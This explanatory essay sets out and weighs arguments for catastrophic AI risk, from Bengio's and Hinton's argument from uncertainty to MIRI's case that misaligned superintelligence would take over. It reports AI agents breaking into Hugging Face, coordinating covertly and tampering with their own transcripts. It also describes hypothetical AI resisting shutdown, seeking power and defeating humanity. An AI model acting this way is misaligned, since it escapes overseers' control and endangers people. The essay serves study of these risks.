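# The argument from uncertainty for catastrophic AI risk: what concerned machine learning scientists claim and what it supports

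## Who are the concerned scientists, and what do they fear?

Since 2023, several of the scientists who created modern artificial intelligence (AI) have called for precautions against a catastrophe, without claiming that one will happen. The two best known are Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who worked at Google until 2023. They and Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, won the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on artificial neural networks. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. For most of their careers, Bengio and Hinton believed that machines as clever as people, and any danger from them, were far in the future.

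### The vocabulary

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out the rules it should follow. Programmers write a procedure that adjusts numbers inside a program, called parameters, until the program's output fits a large body of examples. In deep learning, the branch in which Bengio and Hinton made their names, the parameters are the strengths of the connections in a neural network, a structure that loosely imitates the brain. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are very large networks, with billions or trillions of parameters. Programmers can't simply look up the rules such a network follows, because nobody wrote them. The computer scientist Dan Weld remarked in Conn's *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017) that it is notoriously difficult to understand what a deep network has learned.

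Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that clearly surpasses them at those tasks. Hinton and Bengio think AGI would lead to superintelligence more or less automatically because of the advantages of computer hardware. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio credits Hinton with the point that a machine built on the same principles as a human mind would still calculate exactly and would share what it had learned far faster than people can. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, while computers exchange data many orders of magnitude faster.

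Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, which is a separate problem from making it capable. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton, speaking in Toronto in November 2026, called "being intelligent and wanting what we want" two very different things. He added that a system can give answers people like without pursuing the goals those people had in mind. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. Its largest form is what Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Hinton in Toronto, calls a takeover, in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth instead of humans.

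Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting loss of human freedom, with extinction as the extreme case. Such harm could come from loss of control over AI or from deliberate misuse, and Bengio worries about both.

People in the field share their p(doom), a half-joking name for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. These estimates aren't based on a record of past cases, and two similar figures can refer to quite different events and time spans. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports two such estimates. In December 2024 Hinton put the risk of human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%. In September 2026 Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%.

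### Who changed their minds

"Newly concerned" refers to established deep learning researchers who had thought the danger remote and changed their public position from 2023 onwards. It excludes people who had worked on the subject for years. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, described the danger of superhuman AI with the wrong goals in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has warned of it since the early 2000s. Both men were worried before ChatGPT was released, and both offer an account of why things would go wrong, while the newly concerned rely more on what nobody knows. This difference is not sharp, since Hinton often names causes too, and Bengio took some of his from Russell.

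Bengio's change of mind is the better documented, because he wrote about it in August 2023. He had read a preprint of Russell's book and followed its argument but, by his own account, had not absorbed what it meant for his career. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. Then OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, and he saw clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had achieved this with more computing power, longer training and more or better data, without any new design principle. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also started reading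 the safety literature and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable", a claim he has relied on ever since.

Hinton became concerned by comparing computers with brains. He told The Spectator Australia that for 49 of his 50 years working on neural networks, he believed brains were better than the digital systems that imitate them, but by the spring of 2023 he no longer did. When his interviewer, Lazarus, asked about regret, Hinton said that until very recently the benefits had looked great and certain, and the risks "a long way off and not certain". In that reasoning, uncertainty about the risks was a reason to carry on, but Hinton and Bengio now treat it as a reason for caution. The main thing that changed was how much time they think is left.

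In 2022 and 2023, both men were surprised by how capable AI systems had become and how fast. That made the old question of whether advanced AI would turn against people urgent, but neither man reports a discovery that it would. LeCun, a colleague with the same training, looked at the same systems and stayed calm. The New Statesman records that in April 2023 he dismissed the takeover Hinton feared as "very, very low-probability" and easy enough to prevent.

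### The statements, 2017 to 2024

AI researchers had talked about planning for catastrophe well before this. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered researchers at Asilomar, California, where they drew up 23 principles. Under the Risks Principle, people should plan for and mitigate AI's risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones, with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is roughly the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity.

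Conn put the principle to six researchers and philosophers that March, and their answers anticipate much of the later debate. Bart Selman of Cornell said of the risk that he was "quite certain it's not zero", and he thought even a small probability of a very large harm deserved serious attention. Weld endorsed the principle but was uneasy because he thought it implicitly assumed that the probability of an existential risk from AI is significant. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, found it too vague. He wanted to separate out a further claim, absent from the principle, that many methods of building superhumanly capable AI, including the default ones, pose appreciable existential risks. That is a claim about how the technology works, whereas Selman's reasoning requires only a nonzero probability of a very large harm.

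On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Yudkowsky did not, because he thought six months was far too little. Hinton did not sign either, and he later told Lazarus that he saw no chance of a pause because China would not join.

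Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May 2023, the date of Prakash's (2023) report, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. He had spent more than a decade at the company, and according to Fortune (2023) he left partly to speak out about the growing risks and to press for safeguards. That week he addressed a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by video. In an Associated Press report carried by TRT World, Hinton said AI systems might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "But after that, maybe not." He wished he had a simple remedy to offer, but said, "I'm not sure there is a solution."

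Bengio told the same agency that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton but that announcing doom would help nobody. He called Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person" and himself "more on the optimistic side". Hinton talked about machines that would learn to manipulate people, while Bengio was then mainly concerned that bad actors could use the technology to destabilise democracies, mount cyberattacks and spread disinformation. Others objected to the tone of the warnings. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, said that Hinton was skipping over the discrimination and abuse that AI was already causing. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, called the talk of extinction "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do.

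On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, which also included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, date or cause, so people with very different reasons for worry could sign it. This made it an effective signal of concern, but readers can learn little from it about what any signatory believed.

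Bengio gave his reasons at greater length on his website. In May 2023 he described how a "rogue" AI might come about, and in August he explained how he had changed his mind and why he thinks doubt should lead to action. He takes his example from 1939, when Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction a 10% chance and thought the conservative thing was to play the possibility down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and prepare. Bengio concludes that scientists should not make claims they cannot support, but that people who have to make decisions should still take precautions under uncertainty. He is as critical of certainty about doom as he is of colleagues who dismiss the danger as science fiction, and he writes that he himself "cannot rationally reject the catastrophic possibilities". In July 2024 he published *Reasoning through arguments against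 taking AI safety seriously*, which goes through the objections one by one and returns each time to the point that nobody knows how to make AGI or superintelligence behave as its developers intend.

### Bengio and Hinton in late 2026

Bengio has become more urgent since 2023, but not noticeably more certain. *Davos 2026* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he told an interviewer in January 2026 that people should plan for human-level AI within the next decade, and that developers were making systems ever more powerful without "a steering wheel or a brake". He spoke to the news agency AFP on 15 September, two months after a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that take actions on their own) had broken into the software platform Hugging Face. He described this sort of autonomous action, and no longer misuse by people, as the central threat. In the interview, The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says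 humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, he called the destruction of humanity "one extreme", repeated that it was an extreme, and added that the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious too. He wants treaties and institutions like those that govern nuclear weapons. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build a form of advanced AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars the day after the interview.

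Bengio still sounded hopeful that autumn about what people could do. On 24 November, CBS News gave his next long interview a darker headline: *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

Hinton is more willing to name a number, though with little confidence in it. On 9 September 2026 the BBC's Newsnight asked him about the claim of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) quotes his reply: "We don't know what's going to happen. We should obviously be cautious". He said nobody knew how to estimate the risk, but 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also thought it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. If nobody can give a sensible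 estimate, rejecting 1% while accepting 10% requires a further reason. The only one Hinton offered in the interview was that people have never made anything that might soon be smarter than they are.

His timeline has changed more than his percentage. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, reports him saying that he once thought the catastrophe might be 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer. Two months later in Toronto, Field reports, he conceded that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to make sure it stayed under control. He compared the task to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult. On 13 November he argued strongly for global regulation at a meeting of European Union leaders in Dublin, according to the Irish premier's account in LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’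 of mankind*.

The two men differ in temperament, but both make the argument from uncertainty. Experts disagree about whether AI that surpasses humans would cause a catastrophe, and nobody has a sure way to control such AI, so nobody can rule the catastrophe out. Because the harm could be enormous and irreversible, they argue, governments and developers should take precautions now rather than wait for proof that it is coming.

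## What does the argument from uncertainty say, step by step?

Bengio has made his case mostly in blog posts and replies to objections, so a reader has to collect its steps from several places. In June 2023 Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, answered 23 questions from an imaginary colleague who sees no reason to worry, and wrote that he would "really like to be convinced" of the same. A year later Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, went through the objections he had met since then, many of them in debates with LeCun. In order, the steps are these:

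1. Superintelligence is possible, and it may come soon.
2. Experts disagree about what would happen then, and nobody has the evidence to settle the matter.
3. Nobody has a method that would assure human control over such a system.
4. The worst outcome, human extinction or a lasting loss of freedom, would be irreversible.
5. So people need strong evidence of safety before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

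The first four steps are claims about the world, but the last is about what people ought to do, and it doesn't follow from the others by logic alone. Someone could accept all four and still hold that developers should carry on until somebody shows that the danger is real. To reach the conclusion, Bengio also needs a rule about who has to supply the evidence, and he places that burden of proof on the people who call the technology safe.

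### Where Bengio makes each claim

Bengio argues from biology that superintelligence is possible. He writes in the FAQ that scientists agree brains are biological machines, and that he knows of no evidence that people can't build a machine at least as intelligent. In the 2024 post he added that science gives no reason to think humans are at the peak of intelligence, since computers already beat them at many specialised tasks. He is less sure about timing. In the FAQ he estimated with 95% confidence that superhuman AI would take 5 to 20 years, and two months later he lowered his confidence in that range to 90%. He grants that it could take many decades and says he hopes it will.

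The argument still holds after that concession, because it requires only that nobody can rule out an early date. Laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, so a government that waits until the date is clear may start too late. The imaginary colleague suggests that some hidden obstacle lies ahead, as has often been the case in AI research, and Bengio agrees that there may be one. But companies are spending billions of dollars on overcoming the known obstacles, and he and his colleagues failed to foresee the recent progress. He calls his attitude "agnostic prudence".

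Bengio ends the FAQ by arguing that people should prepare for the whole range of possible futures "precisely because of our disagreements about the future of AI". In August 2023 he explained why he doesn't expect the usual methods to settle these disagreements. AI researchers are used to running controlled experiments, but nobody has any experience of machines smarter than people, and no mathematical model can predict how research, technology and politics will develop over the next decade.

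Bengio compares the dispute to a familiar problem in machine learning, where several models can fit the same data and still make very different predictions where there is little data. The Bayesian remedy is to combine all the models that fit rather than commit to one. In the same way, he thinks, researchers should give some weight to every view that is consistent with facts and logic, including views they reject. He considers the catastrophic view consistent with both. The comparison is a reason to give that view some weight, but it doesn't determine how much.

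Bengio's claim about control is that nobody currently knows how to make AGI or superintelligence behave as its developers intend. In the 2024 post he calls this a "very simple and indisputable fact." He writes that people who tell him not to worry can't name a technical method that demonstrably controls even today's advanced systems. He thinks researchers may well still find a method, and he wants society to make a massive effort to look for one.

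Bengio is more hopeful in parts of the FAQ, where he is "quite confident" that people could build a superhuman system that only answers questions and has no goals of its own, and that such a system would be safe. A few answers later, he describes the same idea as an open research problem. He also warns that a programmer could write a simple wrapper that asks the safe system how to reach some goal and then carries out the answers, as Auto-GPT did with ChatGPT in 2023. A method for building safe AI therefore protects people only if everybody follows it. In 2024 Bengio called this the coordination problem, which he also considers unsolved.

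Irreversibility matters because it removes the usual way of making technology safe, which is to learn from accidents. As Bengio put it in August 2023, "we cannot wait until irreversible damage is done in order to change course". In the FAQ, he worried most that someone might suddenly find an improvement to the algorithms, scale it up, and have a system far more intelligent than any other. The people in charge would have "something like dynamite in their hands", with no earlier case to learn from. He also uses irreversibility to weigh the benefits of AI. In the 2024 post, he argues that a medical advance that doubled life expectancy would not be worth a risk of everyone dying, and that it may be better to cure cancer a bit later.

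Near the start of the 2024 post, Bengio writes that, given the stakes and a plausible case for danger, people should want "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He finds that most of the reassuring arguments he hears fall far short of that standard and amount to the intuitions of people who feel certain.

In the FAQ, Bengio answers the objection that such an uncertain risk deserves little weight. He accepts that people should discount risks for uncertainty, but he distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain". If a scenario seems broadly plausible and only its details are unclear, he thinks people should work on the details rather than dismiss it. This reply depends on the scenario being plausible. Bengio recognizes that mere possibility isn't enough, and he rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager because he thinks the probabilities are not tiny.

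Bengio is less clear about how strong the evidence must be. At different points he asks for a guarantee, for systems that are "demonstrably safe", for a "reliable method" of control, and for assurance that the probability of extinction is "infinitesimal". These are very different standards. Engineers have reliable methods of controlling many dangerous machines, but they could hardly show that the chance of an accident is infinitesimal. A reader might well accept the argument with the weaker standard and reject it with the stricter one.

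### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against serious harm. Bengio already expresses this idea in the FAQ, with phrases such as "agnostic prudence" and "better safe than sorry", and he names the principle twice in the 2024 post.

He first mentions the precautionary principle when he discusses coordination. If all countries and companies could act as one, he writes, they would not strictly need to solve the problem of control, because they could apply the principle together and avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an AGI that nobody controls. Here the principle amounts to a ban on certain experiments. In the next paragraph he writes that rational people who admit their uncertainty will follow "scientific decision theory, which leads to the precautionary principle".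 This second use describes a general attitude that could support anything from research funding to a ban.

Bengio does not derive the precautionary principle from decision theory, and this step in the argument can be challenged. Standard decision theory weights each loss by its probability, but people tend to invoke the precautionary principle when they have no good probabilities.

He has also pointed to precedents. A TIME interviewer recalled that Bengio had cited geo-engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as a technology that people held back from because of high uncertainty and possible harm. Bengio added biological weapons, which he thinks states avoid using because they fear the weapons would harm them too. This second example fits his argument less well, because a state that avoids using biological weapons is protecting itself from a known danger.

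### A poll on four events

In the FAQ, Bengio also tries to put numbers on the risk. He finds it hard to predict a catastrophe directly, so he breaks it into four better-defined events and invites readers, especially those with relevant expertise, to give a probability for each. All four are conditional on society making no relevant change to its structure or regulations. The values in the last column are illustrative and do not come from Bengio.

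| Event | What happens | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford | 0.5 |
| B | Given A, someone deliberately gives such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if achieved | 0.3 |
| C | Given A, someone instructs such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned | 0.3 |
| D | Given A and at least one of B and C, existing defences prevent a catastrophe | 0.7 |

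B is misuse by a person, and C is loss of control, so the poll covers both of the dangers that Bengio worries about. He combines the answers like this:

Risk = PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle factor is the probability that at least one of B and C happens. In the example, the chance that nobody gives the AI a catastrophic goal is 0.7, and the chance that nobody makes it autonomous and misaligned is also 0.7. The chance that neither B nor C happens is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance that at least one happens is 0.51. The probability that the defences fail is 0.3. The risk is 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.3 = 0.0765, or about 7.7%.

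Multiplying 0.7 by 0.7 is correct only if B and C are independent once A has happened, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely. They probably aren't, because if anyone can run a superhuman AI without supervision, both malice and carelessness become more likely, so the two events would tend to occur together. The middle factor would be 0.3 and the risk 4.5% if they always occurred together, compared with 0.6 and 9% if they never did. Bengio says that the product is approximate, and the error from assuming independence is modest compared with the effect of people's answers. Someone who answers 0.2, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95 gets a risk of about 0.1%, and someone who answers 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets about 80%.

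Since respondents will disagree, Bengio says to calculate the final product for each respondent and then average the results. This can give a much higher figure than averaging the answers first. Suppose one person answers 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another answers 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Their average answers are the values in the table, which give a risk of 7.7%. Calculated separately, their risks are about 34% and 0.2%, which average 17%. When the same people are pessimistic about every event, disagreement by itself raises the combined estimate.

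Bengio also concludes from the formula that cutting access to superhuman AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. In the example, if B and C each became 1,000 times less likely, the risk would fall about 850-fold, to roughly 0.009%. This assumes that danger rises in proportion to the number of people who have access, which is more plausible for misuse than for a flaw that every copy of a system shares.

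The total leaves out some of the danger because event A excludes anything that happens after the ten years and any system that only the richest companies can afford to build. Bengio gave the poll to some AI researchers, but in the FAQ he reports only that their answers suggested a significant chance of finding the missing pieces of superhuman AI within a decade.

The formula shows where a sceptic has to be confident, although respondents must supply their own answers. To get a negligible risk, a respondent must believe that cheap superhuman AI is very unlikely within ten years, that hardly anyone will misuse it or lose control of it, or that existing defences will almost certainly hold, or else be fairly confident of several of these at once. Bengio claims that nobody has enough evidence to be that confident.

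### What scientists may claim and what decision-makers must do

An AI researcher could object that this is unscientific, because nobody has established that any of it will happen. Bengio answered in August 2023 that scientists and decision-makers have to be cautious in different ways, a point he credits to Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance.

A scientist can leave a question open until there is proof, but a government can't quite do that. If it does nothing, companies keep building AI, and it has in effect made a choice. So although lack of proof is a good reason not to announce a catastrophe, it is a weak reason not to prepare for one. Bengio never claimed to have shown that AI will kill us, so pointing out that he hasn't does not answer his argument.

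In one of Bengio's historical examples, Szilard wanted to prepare for a nuclear chain reaction in 1939. It turned out to be possible, which makes Szilard's caution look wise in hindsight. In the FAQ, Bengio also mentions the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which physicists went ahead with despite some uncertainty about whether it might ignite the atmosphere. It didn't, but Bengio argues that they should have taken the risk more seriously, and the good outcome doesn't refute that. Together, though, the two cases show that some fears of this kind come true and others don't, and the distinction between the roles doesn't help a decision-maker tell them apart. It also doesn't settle how large a burden a precaution may impose.

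### Irving's coin flip

Two texts from the autumn of 2026 take the argument further, in different directions. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a post he has since left. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a TIME essay of 3 October, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He uses the number to say that experts have yet to settle some of the most basic questions about where AI is going and how safe it will be, and he writes that he is not claiming precision.

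Irving's main addition to the argument is that people can't expect to settle the disagreements until it is too late to change course. Irving thinks this answers an objection that Bengio's point leaves open, that decision-makers who lack the evidence now should wait until they have it. He believes that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he warns against letting "thorny disputes" crowd out urgent discussion.

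This prediction about research could be wrong. Opinions on some disputed questions do change quickly, and Bengio changed his mind about timing within a few months of ChatGPT's release. Irving's claim is more convincing about whether a superintelligent system would stay under control, because the most direct test would be to build one.

Irving also thinks AI development should be paused now, which is more than Bengio asks for in the FAQ and the 2024 post. Bengio had signed the March 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, but in those two texts he calls for research, regulation and treaties. Irving's figure of 50% matters here, despite his disclaimer, because a 50% chance that everyone dies makes a pause look obviously right, while a much smaller figure would leave more to discuss. Unresolved debate alone does not justify 50% rather than, say, 10%.

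In TIME's 2024 profile *Geoffrey Irving*, Irving called alignment solvable but said that progress was slow, so developers might build very powerful systems before they knew how to control them. He doesn't rely on uncertainty alone, and in the essay he goes on to ask what capabilities an AI system would need to kill everyone.

### The intelligence explosion paper

In September 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined 20 other authors in making a more cautious version of the argument. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines the possibility that AI systems take over AI research and development (R&D) and compress years of progress into months or less. The other authors include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. These three signed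 in a personal capacity, according to the Greek report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (InfoCom, 2026).

The possibility rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems do a growing share of the research, the research produces better AI systems, and those systems then do more of it. Bengio outlined this in 2024, writing that a system as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies. Chan and colleagues can now draw on figures from Anthropic, which reports that AI systems completed 1% of its R&D work in March 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, and that the share had reached 26% by August.

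Whether the loop would speed up or fade depends largely on r, the returns to research effort. As a field uses up its easy discoveries, it needs more labour for the same progress. If r is below 1, this effect dominates and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant, and if r is above 1, progress accelerates. The paper cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would reach ten times the present rate within about a year and a half.

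Chan and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on those conditions. The estimates of r come from limited data and simplified models. The evidence on computing power is mixed. The limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments must grow along with the largest models, but nobody knows whether they must. They have no empirical data on which research tasks will resist automation, and no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as training runs that can take three months or more, would delay progress. They add that productivity gains so far are too small to set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close.

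They are just as careful about the consequences. They fear that people would lose oversight of the research. They cite the Hugging Face incident as a warning, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. But they also write, "These potential impacts are uncertain", and give reasons for hope. AI might become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before it does in general, which would give society time to respond. It might also speed up safety research.

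They rest the case for action on the size of the stakes, much as Bengio did in 2023. They conclude that an explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, and that "the high stakes warrant serious further attention". Their demands are modest compared with Irving's pause, and mostly conditional. They want governments to develop, in advance, ways of constraining automated research and to activate them as evidence emerges. Their first priority is to have companies report how much of their research AI systems do, how fast progress is, and how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour. With those figures, researchers could estimate r better and see which of the obstacles are real.

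## How does it differ from arguments that claim to know why catastrophe is likely?

Some of the people who warn of catastrophe don't rest their case on uncertainty. In 2022 Nate Soares, now president of MIRI, put the chance of ruin from AGI within our lifetimes at over 90%. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted under his forum name, So8res (2022), he complained that several people had misunderstood him as saying that the chance of ruin was small but worth worrying about because the harm would be so large.

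Soares makes a mechanism-based argument. He names the causes that would produce a catastrophe and claims that they are likely to operate. Eliezer Yudkowsky had set out the best-known version earlier that year in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points that he called poorly organised. MIRI's *The Problem* is a calmer restatement. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

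### From training to extinction

MIRI's argument starts from the claim that superintelligent systems will pursue goals. In MIRI's sense, an AI pursues a goal if it keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term result, and it needs no feelings or desires to do so. The chess program Stockfish pursues victory in this sense because it keeps looking for a way to win whatever its opponent does. Long and difficult tasks involve unforeseen obstacles, and a system that stopped at each one would never finish. Companies want AI that finishes such tasks, so MIRI expects them to build systems that persist as Stockfish does.

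Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that developers can't choose which goal a system ends up with, because training works on behaviour. A formula called a loss function measures how far the system's output falls short of what the developers asked for. Many different goals could lead to the same good behaviour on the training examples and so get the same score, with the difference appearing only when circumstances change.

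Their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes and left them with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which once led them to eat well. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the gap between enjoying such food and eating healthily was small until people invented fast food and Oreos. For the same reason, he thinks the helpfulness of today's AI systems probably won't carry over to more advanced ones.

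Yudkowsky also explains why a system's abilities should carry over to new circumstances when its goals don't. Training corrects false beliefs because they produce wrong predictions, but a system with the wrong goal can get perfect marks as long as that goal leads it to give the right answers. Human raters add to the problem because they make predictable mistakes, and a system that has learned exactly what they reward has learned those mistakes too.

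Yudkowsky stresses that evolution is the only process of this kind known to have produced general intelligence. That makes it relevant, but it is a single case, and developers, unlike natural selection, can examine a system, change the training data and start again. In *The Problem*, MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but maintains that both find simple, barely adequate solutions first and build on them. An analogy with biology can't establish that neural networks learn this way.

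Yudkowsky and Soares think a wrong goal would rarely lead to harmless behaviour, because of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals call for many of the same intermediate ones. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this with driving, where people have all sorts of destinations but nearly everyone has to stop for fuel. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches it off or gives it a different goal, and if it controls more energy and materials. It could therefore come into conflict with people without being hostile towards them. MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a construction site.

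MIRI expects people to lose the conflict because a superintelligent system would develop technology much faster than they could. It asks readers to picture a nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about 200 years of thinking a week. MIRI admits that experiments and construction would slow them down, but says they could replace slow tests with careful planning, as designers of space probes do. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) treats speed, mathematical ability and several other advantages as each enough by itself for AI to outperform people, so showing that one of them is unimportant would do little to weaken its argument.

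Nobody can say how such a system would win, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know. The middle part of their book describes one way disaster might happen, but only as an example, according to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten. They don't think this uncertainty weakens their argument, because an amateur playing the chess engine Stockfish can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win.

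The claim that everyone would die is easier to dispute than the claim that people would lose control. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, one commenter guessed that killing people could increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. According to another passage in the discussion, even a tiny preference for keeping people alive would matter more than such a small gain, but so would a tiny preference for killing them. The same commenter put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%.

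Like Bengio, Yudkowsky fears a mistake that nobody can correct. He argues that engineers couldn't repair a superintelligent system with the wrong goals, because the system would stop them. He says that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on this "first critical try". Practice on weaker systems helps less than one would hope, because a weak system never has a real opportunity to take over. MIRI compares such practice to testing whether someone would abuse power in real life by giving them power in a board game while they know you're watching. Steven Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because its designers, despite having precise engineering to rely on, failed to anticipate conditions that they could only approximate on Earth.

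Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts. He writes that if they had a textbook from a century in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

### Why over 90%?

Even if all of this were true, people would still have a fair chance of survival if they had a way to avoid the problem. Much of *AGI Ruin* explains why Yudkowsky thinks they don't. A careful company can't protect the world by holding back, because he expects five others to have the same destructive capability two years after the leader. Building a weak, harmless system wouldn't stop those others either. He concludes that somebody would have to build a system powerful enough to stop every rival project, and get it right the first time. He would accept a system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks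 the field is not on course to produce even that.

Soares reaches his figure by listing what has to go right. At least one organisation must have a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work without an AGI to study. The managers who decide whether to switch the system on must tell real solutions from fake ones under immense pressure.

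Multiplying probabilities along a list like this is risky because the conditions may be correlated. If three conditions each have a 40% chance and are independent, all three hold 6.4% of the time, but if they always occur together, they hold 40% of the time. Soares accepts the point and grants that humanity's chances are better than the product. He thinks the conditions are correlated mainly through human competence, which he rates very low. His example is the American response to COVID-19, when the federal government banned private tests and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He says his argument would collapse if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. His 90% therefore depends on a judgement about institutions as well as on machine learning, and someone could accept his whole account of training and power and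 still reach a much lower estimate.

A commenter called titotal objected that Soares never states one of his most important premises, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, replied that people are bad at science compared with what is possible, because evolution never selected them for it. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about the board game Go after some 72 hours of playing against itself. He granted that this proves nothing about sciences that depend on physical data. Three years later, Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and likewise thought that its conclusion depended on open questions.

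### The two arguments compared

| | Argument from uncertainty | Yudkowsky and Soares's argument |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true | A catastrophe is plausible, and nobody has an assured way to prevent it | Superintelligent systems will have unintended goals, seek power and get it, and people will have no second chance |
| Who carries the burden of proof | People who call the technology safe | People who predict disaster |
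| How it responds to good news | Worry falls as evidence of safety builds up, but only strong evidence ends it | Good behaviour by today's systems counts for little |
| What happens if one step is false | Another plausible route to catastrophe can take its place | The prediction loses its near-certainty, though a large risk may remain |
| What probability it implies | Anything that isn't negligible | Over 90% |

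The two arguments carry different burdens of proof because their claims differ in strength. Bengio only has to show that his opponents lack evidence, but anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% has to justify that number. Yudkowsky objects to demands for certainty. He thinks a civilisation with good prospects would answer such a warning with a plan, or with a reason why the danger isn't real, and never with "How can you be sure that will happen". On policy, MIRI places the burden where Bengio does. It wants nobody to build superintelligence at least until there is a scientific consensus that people would survive it.

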